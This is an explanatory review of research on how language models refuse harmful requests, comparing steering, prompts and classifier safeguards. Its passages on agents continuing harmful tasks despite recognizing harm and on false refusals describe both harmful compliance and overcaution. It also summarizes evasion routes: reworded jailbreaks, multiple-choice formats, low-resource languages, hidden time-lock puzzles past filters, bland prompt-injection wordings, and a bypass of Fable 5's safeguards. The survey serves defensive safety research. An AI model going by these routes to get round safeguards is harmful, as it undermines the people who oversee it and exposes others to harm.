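To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. The model answered "No" about someone who wants to bake a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the refusal direction elicits refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm, which supports the sceptic's view that an elicited refusal can be a shallow trigger.

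However, "No" is also a typical refusing word. A reader pointed this out on the forum LessWrong, under a summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and one of the researchers agreed that the direction may work in a "more shallow" way, by directly eliciting refusal tokens. In an example from slides by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, the model was asked whether a request to make a bomb could cause harm. It answered "Certainly", but answered "No" when the refusal direction was added. The vector probably just made the word "No" more likely, rather than convincing the model that bombs are harmless. This supports the idea of a switch, but it also means the test can't show that the model's judgement stayed the same, because the push towards "No" would hide any change.

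Even if both premises hold, they concern refusals of harmless requests. With a harmful request, the vector adds to whatever harm the model has already detected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when a score passes 10, and that the burglar's request scores 8 and the homeowner's 2. Adding 9 makes the model refuse both, while adding 3 makes it refuse only the burglar, partly because of the harm it detected.

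The sceptic therefore needs evidence from weak steering as well as strong. Joad and colleagues provide some in their study of eleven kinds of refusal. Even when they weakened the steering, false refusals rose alongside correct ones. At least in the three models they tested, no steering strength seems to increase refusals of harmful requests alone.

### The case that a nudge connects recognition to refusal

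The separation between harmfulness and refusal also supports a more hopeful view. The reminded locksmith already knew that the burglar didn't live in the house. She just wasn't thinking about her promise. If a model registers harm and still answers, a nudge might similarly supply the missing step. This argument has three premises:

1. Models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.
2. They still represent it in cases where they fail to refuse.
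3. The nudge makes refusal depend on that representation.

Showing that the model represents harmfulness separately requires causal evidence, because a probe can often find information in activations that the model never uses. The cake experiment provides some causal evidence. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm, even though the word it ordinarily uses to refuse favored the opposite answer.

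There is also good evidence that a model can still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left a strong harmfulness signal, and that retraining models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harmfulness signal. They used this signal to build a detector that was right 75% of the time on persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

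*SafeDepth* (2026) measured how often this kind of failure occurs in one model. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe classified the model's activations as dangerous partway through the network, but the model still gave a harmful answer. *SEAM* (2026) found something similar in AI agents that operate a computer. Researchers showed agents the pages of a task and asked them whether to stop. When agents reasoned before answering, they said to stop on 90–97% of harmful tasks and only 9–15% of near-identical harmless ones. But when they carried out the tasks themselves, they often went ahead with the harmful ones.

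But the harmfulness signal doesn't always appear before the reply starts. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B. Just before the reply, one kind left the harmfulness signal intact and suppressed refusal, another did the reverse, and the last suppressed both. Once the model had begun a harmful reply, the harmfulness signal was strong for two of the three kinds and moderate for the other. The refusal signal also returned for the two with strong harmfulness signals, but too late to change the reply. In some of these cases, a nudge that acts only before the reply would have no harmfulness signal to connect to refusal.

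The premise that the nudge creates a link between recognizing harm and refusing is the hardest to support. Recognition doesn't lead to refusal by itself. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the components that carry refusal and then greatly amplified the model's representation of harm, but refusals did not return. The strength of the link also varied among intact models. When the researchers steered harmless requests to look harmful, Qwen2.5 and Mistral refused in more than 93% of the cases where the steering took effect. Llama 3.1 rarely refused, and in 90.5% of cases it answered with warnings instead.

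Training can apparently strengthen the link. Chua and colleagues measured how far activations lie along the harmfulness and refusal directions, as cosine similarities p(harm) and p(refuse), and trained the model to minimise

- max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refuse)) for a harmful request
- max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(refuse)) for a harmless one

Here m is the level that both signals should reach. If m is 0.3 and a jailbreak gives a harmfulness signal of 0.4 and a refusal signal of −0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, all of it from the refusal signal. Chua and colleagues applied the same penalties during the first 32 tokens of the reply, to catch harm that the model detects late. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5-7B, and both made fewer false refusals than the original models.

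This is the best evidence that tying refusal to recognition is useful, but it doesn't prove that one now causes the other. The loss scores the two signals separately, so training could lower it by raising each independently. The researchers also trained the model directly on refusal text. All of this training changes the weights, which a nudge doesn't do.

Nudges differ in whether they could link refusal to the model's own recognition of harm. A fixed vector added to every request contains no information about the request, so at most it lowers the threshold for refusing. A gate makes refusal depend on harm, but only through the added software. A reminder, or Zhang and colleagues' method of reopening the reply, leaves the decision to the model, so these nudges are the most likely to elicit refusals based on its own recognition of harm. Confirming this would require suppressing the model's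 harmfulness signal while the nudge is on and checking whether the elicited refusals disappear, which none of these studies does.

Counting refusals can't show whether a refusal is a stable disposition or a shallow trigger. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) explains that the same drop in refusals could occur because the model no longer recognizes harmful requests or because recognizing them no longer leads it to refuse, and that these problems need opposite remedies. More safety training data might restore recognition, while the second problem calls for repairing how the model uses what it already represents.

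The text of a refusal is only weak evidence of whether the model recognized the danger. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that accept images, scores recognition and refusal separately. It counts a refusal as genuine if it shows some understanding of the danger, and as *blind* if not. The drugged locksmith's refusals would be blind. But a model can also make up a reason to fit its refusal, as Gemma did when it called yoga dangerous.

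### How much refusal lies in the opening words

For persistence deep into a reply, the best-known evidence is the 2024 work of Qi and colleagues. They paired each of their harmful instructions with a harmful answer and compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at every token of those answers. At each position, they measured how far the two versions' predictions differed:

D = sum over all tokens of P(chat) × log [P(chat) ÷ P(base)]

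The result, D, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and is zero when the two models agree. Suppose a reply can continue in only two ways. If the chat model gives a refusing opening a 98% chance and the base model gives it 10%, D is about 2.2. Later in a harmful answer, if the chat model gives the next harmful word a 52% chance and the base model gives it 50%, D is below 0.001.

The chat models differed from the untrained ones mainly in the first few tokens. After that, the chat models continued a harmful answer much as the untrained ones would have. As the researchers supplied more of the harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

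Qi and colleagues blame the training data, because people who write sample replies don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse. Methods that reward good replies don't fill the gap, because a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful beginning for them to penalise. The resulting safeguard is also easy to remove. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates, and the biggest changes were again in the opening tokens.

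Their results with forced prefixes support the sceptical view. The base version of Gemma 7B, which had no refusal training, gave harmful replies 85.4% of the time without a prefix, 14.1% with "I apologize" and 1.0% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Ordinary text rarely follows such an opening with the requested help, so the model could have refused by continuing that pattern, whatever the request was.

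These models are from 2023 and early 2024, and newer training methods can affect text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with a standard preference method on three models. The staged method suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply.

Models that reason before answering also fit the older picture less neatly. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that Qwen 3 begins its reasoning with "Okay," whether or not it will refuse, and that simple phrase-matching can't detect a refusal in the first thousand tokens. Such a model therefore doesn't settle on refusing in its opening word.

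### How training shapes what a nudge can reach

The three training methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared give a rare chance to see two of the five tests side by side. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 2,000 disguised harmful prompts from a collection called WildJailbreak, and on harmless lookalikes from XSTest:

| Training of Gemma-2-9B | Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused |
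|---|---|---|
| Imitating good replies | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Imitating replies that reason about safety | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference method (ORPO) | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Training the model to imitate good replies did badly on both tests, which were answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and refusing harmful requests that have been reworded. Training on reasoning let Gemma answer the harmless requests but left it easy to fool with rewording. The preference method resisted rewording but did badly on the harmless requests. None of the three methods produced refusals that clearly pass both tests, so an intervention that only strengthens the model's existing tendency to refuse would keep one weakness or the other.

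Their steering experiments bear on where a nudge might connect recognition to refusal. They steered each model towards refusal in two sets of layers. The *recognition layers* had the strongest difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They found the *execution layers* by copying activations from one prompt's run into another's and seeing which layers most affected refusal.

Steering the recognition layers worked better than steering the execution layers. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, it reduced the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the execution layers. In Qwen3-8B trained on good replies, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. This would be expected under the connecting view if steering strengthens a harm signal that later layers act on. But Gemma's recognition layers also come earlier, so the steering has more layers in which to take effect,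 and the steering vector mixes harm with refusal.

The side effects of steering varied by model. Gemma's accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed stable, while Qwen's collapsed when the researchers steered its recognition layers. Llama-3.1-8B was the most fragile. After training on good replies, it got 35.5% of the questions right without steering, 16.5% with mild steering and none at twice that strength, so a refusal from a model in that state is weak evidence of any disposition.

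Refusals were somewhat unstable even without a nudge. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same preference-trained Gemma twice with matched settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refused to answered. Small experiments on elicited refusals need repeated runs because researchers may otherwise mistake this noise for an effect of the nudge.

The wording of refusals in the training data also matters. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examines why one direction in the activations controls so much refusal in OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model. Training makes the first word of each sample refusal more likely, which changes the activations. If every refusal begins with the same word, most of these changes point in the same direction.

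He measured how spread out the changes are with the *stable rank*:

stable rank = total squared size ÷ squared size along the strongest direction

A stable rank of 1 means that everything lies along one direction. For the opening words, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals begin with "I" and 4 if four openings are equally common. Inside the model, the differences between harmful and harmless prompts had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3.

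Labunets then fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using between one and 16 different openings, and stopped each run when the model refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the stable rank rose, and removing a single direction suppressed fewer refusals.

This helps the sceptic, because the questions were harmless and so harm can't explain the pattern. A refusal direction seems to partly reflect the words with which a model learned to refuse, which fits with the "No" about the bomb. Varied wording makes a refusal harder to remove, but that doesn't show that the refusal responds to harm, since the refusals that became harder to remove in this experiment were of innocent chemistry questions. The study covers only one small model and the removal of one direction at a time.

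### The same question in another form

A disposition to refuse should depend on what someone asks for, whatever the form of the answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested this with a standard exam of 3,668 questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B the questions in open form and in the exam's usual multiple-choice form.

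Both models refused some of the open-ended questions, Llama far more often than Qwen. In multiple-choice form, they refused almost none, and they answered the questions they had previously refused about as accurately as the rest. When Llama read open-ended questions that it usually refused, its activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11–0.12 with the refusal direction. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless questions.

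The instruction about the form of the answer caused most of the effect. On questions that Llama usually refused, adding it cut the probability of a first word typical of a refusal from about 50% to 5%. The researchers also disabled ten *attention heads* (components that move information between tokens), chosen because they promoted the answer letters, and the probability of the refusing word rose from under 1% to about 5%. This suggests that choosing an answer competes with refusing, although most of the refusal did not return, and almost none did in Qwen.

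Llama settled on its letter in the same way for questions that it usually refused and for questions that it never refused. The format works like a shallow trigger in reverse, by switching refusal off. A weaker response to harm might be reasonable when a model only picks a letter, because a letter gives away less than a full explanation, but that difference in harm doesn't seem to be why Llama answered.

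Nudges may have the same weakness. If a reminder works by making the reply more likely to start with a refusing word, a format that rules out such words could cancel its effect. Epifantsev and colleagues tested ordinary trained refusals, not nudged ones, so this remains a prediction.

Translation is a harder test, because the model may not understand the request. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful prompts into 18 languages, each with a harmless twin that kept the same sentence structure, and tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate was about 8% in the languages with the most training data and approached 80% in the languages with the least. In the languages with the least, the rate was about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 35% for Aya Expanse 8B.

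These figures may overstate the danger. Ifebi and colleagues counted every coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, so a useless answer from a model that misunderstood the question would also count.

They also trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in each language. They measured how often a probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, the probes reached at least 0.85, even where the model often failed to refuse. In two of the languages with the least data, the probes were close to 0.5 in the later layers. A nudge might therefore restore refusals in the middle group by connecting them to harm that the model already represents, but in the lowest group the model may represent too little of that harm for this to work.

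A fixed steering vector might still cause the model to refuse a harmful request translated into a language in which it doesn't recognize the harm, because the vector's effect doesn't depend on recognition. That would look like robustness to translation, but the model would also refuse harmless requests in every language.

Ifebi and colleagues also compared the strength of the harmfulness and refusal signals across languages. In Qwen, the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.53. In Llama and Aya, the refusal signal tended to weaken as the harmfulness signal grew stronger, with correlations of −0.68 and −0.79. *Knowing without Acting*, using a quite different method, also found the two closely linked in Qwen2.5 and loosely linked in Llama 3.1. So whether a nudge can work by helping the model recognize harm may depend as much on the model as on the nudge.

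### Results on each test

Many of these experiments test refusals that models learned in training. There is less evidence on elicited refusals, and most of it comes from small open models.

Steering can remain effective when attackers reword requests, as AlphaSteer did on Gemma-2-9B. None of the studies discussed here measures a nudge's effect in each language separately. The deployed model Fable 5.1 gave far fewer harmful responses with the Claude app's system prompt than without it, but Anthropic's overall figure for seven languages could hide a weak result in one of them.

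A forced prefix or an early push can become less effective as the reply goes on. Reopening the reply works much better on small open models. It also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, though in a research test rather than as a deployed safeguard.

Fixed vectors clearly fail the test of harmless lookalikes, which are acceptable requests that resemble harmful ones. Gated steering and AlphaSteer can come close to passing, but they use added software to tell the requests apart, so their success is evidence about the whole product rather than the model alone. Results with the Claude app's prompt are better evidence that the model itself is selective, since Fable 5.1 rarely refused acceptable requests even with its production safeguards off. However, Anthropic's test requests may have been easier than XSTest's deliberate lookalikes.

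On Phi-3 Mini, a safety prompt nearly halved the success of attacks spread over several turns. The Claude app's prompt also helped Fable 5.1 in simulated conversations about self-harm, though much of the improvement was in the advice it gave. Neither result shows whether a particular refusal weakens as the user keeps asking, but *SEAM* gives a reason to check. Agents about to complete a harmful task judged that they should stop in 29–45% of cases when the decisive fact was on the page in front of them, but in only 2–14% when they had read it several screens earlier. A reminder at the start of a long task might lose its effect in the same way.

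Evidence on whether a refusal lasts after the intervention that elicited it ends is indirect and mixed. The mathematics model in *ALIGNBEAM* dropped its refusal once the safer model's influence ended. But when Yang, Meier and colleagues steered a small reasoning model away from refusing, about half of the effect remained after the steering stopped, carried by the reasoning already in the context. The effect of steering towards refusal might persist in the same way. None of the studies discussed here stops such an intervention partway through a conversation and measures what the model does next, in either a small open model or a deployed one.

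## Resistance to deliberate evasion

A refusal that works in ordinary use may still fail against someone trying to defeat it, because they can reword a request as often as they like and need only one version to succeed.

### Why a separate classifier should help

The case for blocks has three premises:

1. An attacker's text influences everything the main model computes afterwards, including whatever makes it refuse.
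2. A nudge stops a harmful answer only if that same model refuses.
3. A separate classifier does its own computation, so text that gets an answer from the main model may still look harmful to the classifier.

If all three hold, the attacker needs text that defeats two systems at once:

P(success) = P(model answers) × P(classifier misses it | model answers)

Suppose the model answers 10% of the burglar's disguised requests, and the classifier misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the requests get through. If the classifier misses exactly the requests that the model answers, 10% get through, the same as without the classifier.

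The first premise follows from how language models work, and there is evidence that it matters in practice. According to Anthropic's September system card, experts who reviewed long conversations with Fable 5.1 found that the model "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn". The Claude app's system prompt partly corrected this. With the prompt, the model handled 100% of simulated conversations about child safety appropriately, up from 84% (±6) without it. A nudge can therefore help a model under pressure, but the simulated users followed a written plan and weren't searching for weaknesses in the prompt.

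The third premise is weaker for a probe, which reads the main model's activations. An attack that distorts those activations might defeat the model and the probe together. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their text classifier tended to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. *ARGUS* (2025), a defence for models that accept images, combines two parts that are less independent, because both depend on the same activations. It steers the model away from instructions hidden in its input, then uses a probe to check whether the steering worked. If it didn't, the software replaces the reply with a fixed refusal.

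The case for blocks overlooks an advantage of steering, which is that a user's message can contradict a system prompt but can't remove a steering vector. The user's text still determines where the activations start, though, so a disguised request that starts far enough from refusal can get an answer even after the software adds the vector, as the request at (−2, 1) did in the earlier example. A vector strong enough to make the model refuse that request would also make it refuse the homeowner. A gate reduces this problem, but attackers can then try to evade its detector, which reads activations shaped by their text.

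All of this applies only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove either kind of safeguard.

### What a weaker filter can miss

To save computation, developers usually make a classifier much smaller than the model it guards, so it may fail to understand a disguised request that the main model understands well. Llama Guard 3, for instance, missed many persuasion-based jailbreaks that Zhao, Huang and colleagues could detect from Qwen2's activations.

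Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this worry in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They show that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a way of locking a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a long calculation. The standard version hides the message behind the number

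s = r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Finding s takes t squarings, one after another, and extra computers don't speed this up. The person who sets the puzzle can take a shortcut, because they know which two prime numbers multiply to give n. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the slow way is to square ten times, taking the remainder each time, which gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody can find the two primes in a reasonable time.

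In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve, then encodes the result in a prompt that reads like any other. The filter passes the prompt because it looks harmless. The model then decodes the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved.
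- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter can't see the model's weights or activations while it is in use.
- The model is one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds.

The last assumption limits the result most. Ball and colleagues prove that such a model could exist, not that ordinary models behave this way. They accept that its behaviour is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. They also prove versions of the result that hold for much more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key.

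Filtering the answer is easier, since the answer to a hidden question about burglary would still be about burglary. Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers this case and holds even for filters that run for longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm in the answer is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients, which is much harder to recognise as harmful than a recipe for a nerve agent.

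They conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, assuming those filters can't see inside it. That is a fair warning about relying on a small text-only filter such as Llama Guard. It applies less well to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which include a probe that reads the model's activations. The theorems also don't show that nudges work any better. A model built to obey hidden requests might well ignore a reminder to refuse them.

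### Attacks on Claude Fable 5

The most detailed public tests of a deployed block concern Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. For them, Anthropic wrote realistic attack tasks that models like Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if an attacker couldn't get Fable 5 to complete one, the reason was probably the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

One of the attackers was a version of Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. It could spend up to 400 turns on a task and go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic reports in the June system card that the attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its default safeguards. It got Fable 5 to complete 5%.

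Fable 5's underlying model is much better at cyberattacks than either Opus model, so the drop must come from its safeguards. But the test doesn't separate the effect of the classifiers from that of Fable 5's own refusals. Anthropic ran the test itself, on its own tasks, and doesn't consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

By 5 June 2026, a public competition with cash rewards had received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, to get past safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts succeeded at a single task. However, participants were attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier but a different probe, trained for that model. They also couldn't heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as real attackers often can. A private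 competition on Fable 5 itself received only about 2,000 submissions, none successful.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had more success. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. These were interim results, and the institute warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models based on how long this took.

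The safeguards' near-perfect record on ExploitBench does not measure their resistance to evasion, because nobody had disguised those attempts. The testers needed only a few hours to get past the safeguards, which shows how much harder it is to recognise an attempt designed to avoid a flag.

Other testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, used Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, but needed five days to adapt an earlier method to the launch version. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to obtain ransomware and failed.

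Anthropic expects these classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but it doesn't expect them to be unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

Tests of the successor, Fable 5.1, show a limit that a better classifier might not remove. Trajectory Labs tested it for about 74 hours and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that its policy permits one outright, and that in the other ten Fable 5.1 had answered only requests that looked defensive or educational. In four of those ten, the testers got a working attack, but a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. In such a case, the classifier can label every request correctly and still fail to detect their purpose. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce similar results without Fable's help.

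### The bypass that took Fable 5 offline

The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 three days after the model became public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past the safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone from 12 June until 1 July.

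According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic disputed a public claim that someone had broken the safeguards with prompts alone, saying that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

Anthropic took the Amazon report more seriously but considered the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic believed the method had only got past the blocks on probably harmless requests, which are there as a safety margin.

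It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for this increase, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. The 99% figure also covers only one known method, and an attacker who learns that it no longer works will try something else.

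The episode does show a practical strength of blocks, since Anthropic closed a specific gap within about two weeks without retraining Fable 5. A developer can revise a system prompt even faster, but can't be as sure the model will follow it.

A count of jailbreaks says little about how serious they are. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks of cyber safeguards. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever its other ratings. For example, a jailbreak that revealed the serious Log4Shell flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have scored high then but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

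### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

The June system card describes two tests of the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the harmful single requests. The UK institute's testers instead developed a new jailbreak for these safeguards and got answers to single requests within hours.

*AlcaTRAz* (2026), a study of a defence that rewrites prompts, distinguishes three levels of attacker. The first doesn't know that a defence exists. The second knows that one exists but not how it works, and the third knows exactly how it works and can optimise against it. The study tests the defence only against the first and doesn't claim that it would withstand the third.

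Adapting helps even if each attempt is unlikely to work. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

The tests of steering in the earlier sections differ too much from those of Fable 5 to show which method is more resistant, even though the steering figures look much better. With AlphaSteer or AdaSteer, some models resisted more than 90% of jailbreaks, but those tests used known kinds of jailbreak on small models, mostly to obtain a harmful piece of text. Fable 5's 5% comes from a test in which the attacker responded to each block, on tasks that could take hundreds of turns.

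### Nudges and filters against the same attacks

A fairer comparison would use one model and the same attackers for every method. Several studies do part of this. Chawla and colleagues compared a safety prompt, a forced prefix and Llama Guard on one base model. *DoubtProbe* (2026) includes safety reminders and three versions of Llama Guard in one comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B. For a 2026 survey also called *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues tested several kinds of defence on two small models against nine jailbreaks. The results depended heavily on the model and the attack, so no method was best everywhere. They also found that filtering the final reply could hide earlier harm, when a model working as an agent had already made unsafe plans or used its tools unsafely.

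None of these comparisons includes steering. The closest test that does is in *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), but it concerns a different problem, *indirect prompt injection*, in which a web page or email that the model reads for an innocent user contains an attacker's instructions. The goal is for the model to ignore those instructions and continue the user's task, not to refuse.

CounterSteer finds the direction in activation space that makes text act as an instruction. The software then subtracts a fixed vector along that direction from every token that came from a tool, such as a retrieved email. Russinovich compared this with prompts and filters on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, using 180 known attack cases:

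| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Prompt that marks off retrieved text | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Reminder in the prompt | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 20.5% | 100% |
| PIGuard filter | 1.1% | 58.2% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |

He then used an automated attacker that kept rewriting its instructions against the defended model. After six rounds, it succeeded 67.3% of the time with no defence and 17.5% against CounterSteer. The prompts gave little protection, and PromptGuard-2 gave almost none. PIGuard resisted the attacks well, but it also stopped the model from completing about two in five ordinary tasks.

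These results count against any general claim that blocks resist attack better than steering. They also support the argument that steering acts on the model's activations, which an attacker can't write to. Even when Russinovich gave an attacker the exact vector and its strength, the attacker succeeded in only 2 of 52 cases.

CounterSteer was weaker against attacks that change a detail of an action the user requested, rather than introduce a new action. With 24 wordings to try in each case, an attacker got past it in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 when there was no defence. The most successful wordings were bland corrections, which were too unlike commands for the vector to suppress. Attackers can therefore evade even a vector that is always on if their wording is mild enough. Only a model whose developers had retrained it against such attacks did much better, failing in one of 18 cases.

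None of 2,052 test cases built from earlier human attacks got past CounterSteer. But when an attacker searched for new wordings that would make the model take an action the attacker chose, 0.7% of attempts worked, and the attacker succeeded in 3 of 18 cases.

These results don't apply directly to harmful requests. The software can identify which tokens came from an email and safely weaken every instruction in them, because the model shouldn't obey any. It can't do that to the burglar's message, because the homeowner's message arrives in the same place and the model should follow it. The filters were also small, ready-made classifiers, much simpler than Fable 5's, and Russinovich was testing his own method. No study discussed here compares how well prompts, steering and blocks on the same model withstand people who adapt their attacks to get harmful answers.

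### Training disguised requests to look plain

Another option is *activation consistency training*, which changes the model itself by teaching it to process a disguised harmful request as it would the plain version. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested it on five open models that reason before answering.

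Each training example pairs a plain harmful request with a disguised version. The two share almost no words, but both end with the same few markers, usually about six tokens, that announce the start of the reply. Training minimises

L = sum over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(new model, disguised) − h(original model, plain)‖²

The double bars mean the length of the difference between the two lists of activations. In the two-number example, suppose the model refuses the burglar's plain request, which has activations (4, 1), but answers a disguised version, which has activations (1, 2). The squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10. Training reduces it by moving the disguised request's activations towards (4, 1), where the model already refuses. The same loss on ordinary requests keeps their activations where they were.

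Many jailbreaks disguise a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly. Eliciting the model's own refusals targets these cases, but it can't help with requests that the original model would answer even when asked plainly. The method needs little data. Shah and colleagues used about 100 pairs and 100 ordinary requests per model.

Activation consistency training cut the success rate of known jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five models. A separate attacking model was then trained against each defended model. These attackers succeeded almost every time against the undefended versions, but their success rate fell to near zero on three of the five defended models. A rival method, which trains the model to imitate its own reply to the plain request, was much less reliable against these attackers.

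Shah and colleagues also tested both methods against prompt injection, and the results on gpt-oss-20b show why fixed tests can mislead. The rival method did better on one set of known attacks, with an attack success rate of 4.4%, compared with 29.6% for activation consistency training. But it did worse against the trained attacker, which succeeded 57.4% of the time, compared with 37.0% for activation consistency training. Neither method withstood that attacker on a small Gemma 4 model.

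The training also gives some protection against harmful reasoning. Shah and colleagues replaced a trained model's reasoning with text in which the original model had reasoned its way to helping. The trained model often refused anyway, while the rival method's model tended to follow the reasoning and help. This may be because the training acts on tokens that come before the reasoning starts.

The training changes the model much like a steering vector would. Shah and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between the trained and original versions of Qwen3-8B, then added that average to the original model as it ran. At high strength, this made the original model refuse almost all jailbreaks. False refusals stayed near zero at moderate strength but rose to about 21% at the highest. A developer might therefore get some of the benefit by adding the vector, without retraining the deployed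 model. But Shah and colleagues didn't test the vector against an attacker trained to defeat it.

The method lowered general-knowledge scores by a few points, and those scores don't measure whether the model had started refusing homeowners. Shah and colleagues don't claim that the method protects against attackers who can see the model's internals, and they don't know whether the effect would survive further training.

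## False refusals and what they cost

A safeguard strict enough to slow a determined attacker will also stop some people who mean no harm. Some of these false refusals are mistakes, and others result from the developer's deliberate choices.

A programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running Python program. The request is harmless, so refusing it is a mistake, probably caused by the safeguard reacting to the word "kill".

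Refusing to tell a virology student how flu viruses get into human cells is a false refusal, because any textbook has the answer. But Anthropic deliberately set up Claude Fable 5 to block almost all biology questions at launch, even though it expected this to frustrate legitimate users, so a classifier that flagged the student's question then was working as intended.

If a web developer asks for a login page that resists attacks and Fable 5's classifiers block the request, the safety margin is the likely cause, because Anthropic classes secure coding as benign. Anthropic chose a threshold that it knew would block some requests like this one, even though it didn't want to block them.

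Better training data can fix the first problem. A developer can fix the other two more quickly by moving the threshold, but then more harmful requests will get through.

People can also disagree about what counts as a false refusal. When Fable 5 blocks an authorised break-in test, the block is correct under Anthropic's policy but a false refusal from the tester's point of view.

### When a safety margin is worth its cost

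A developer who wants to minimise the expected loss should block a request when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

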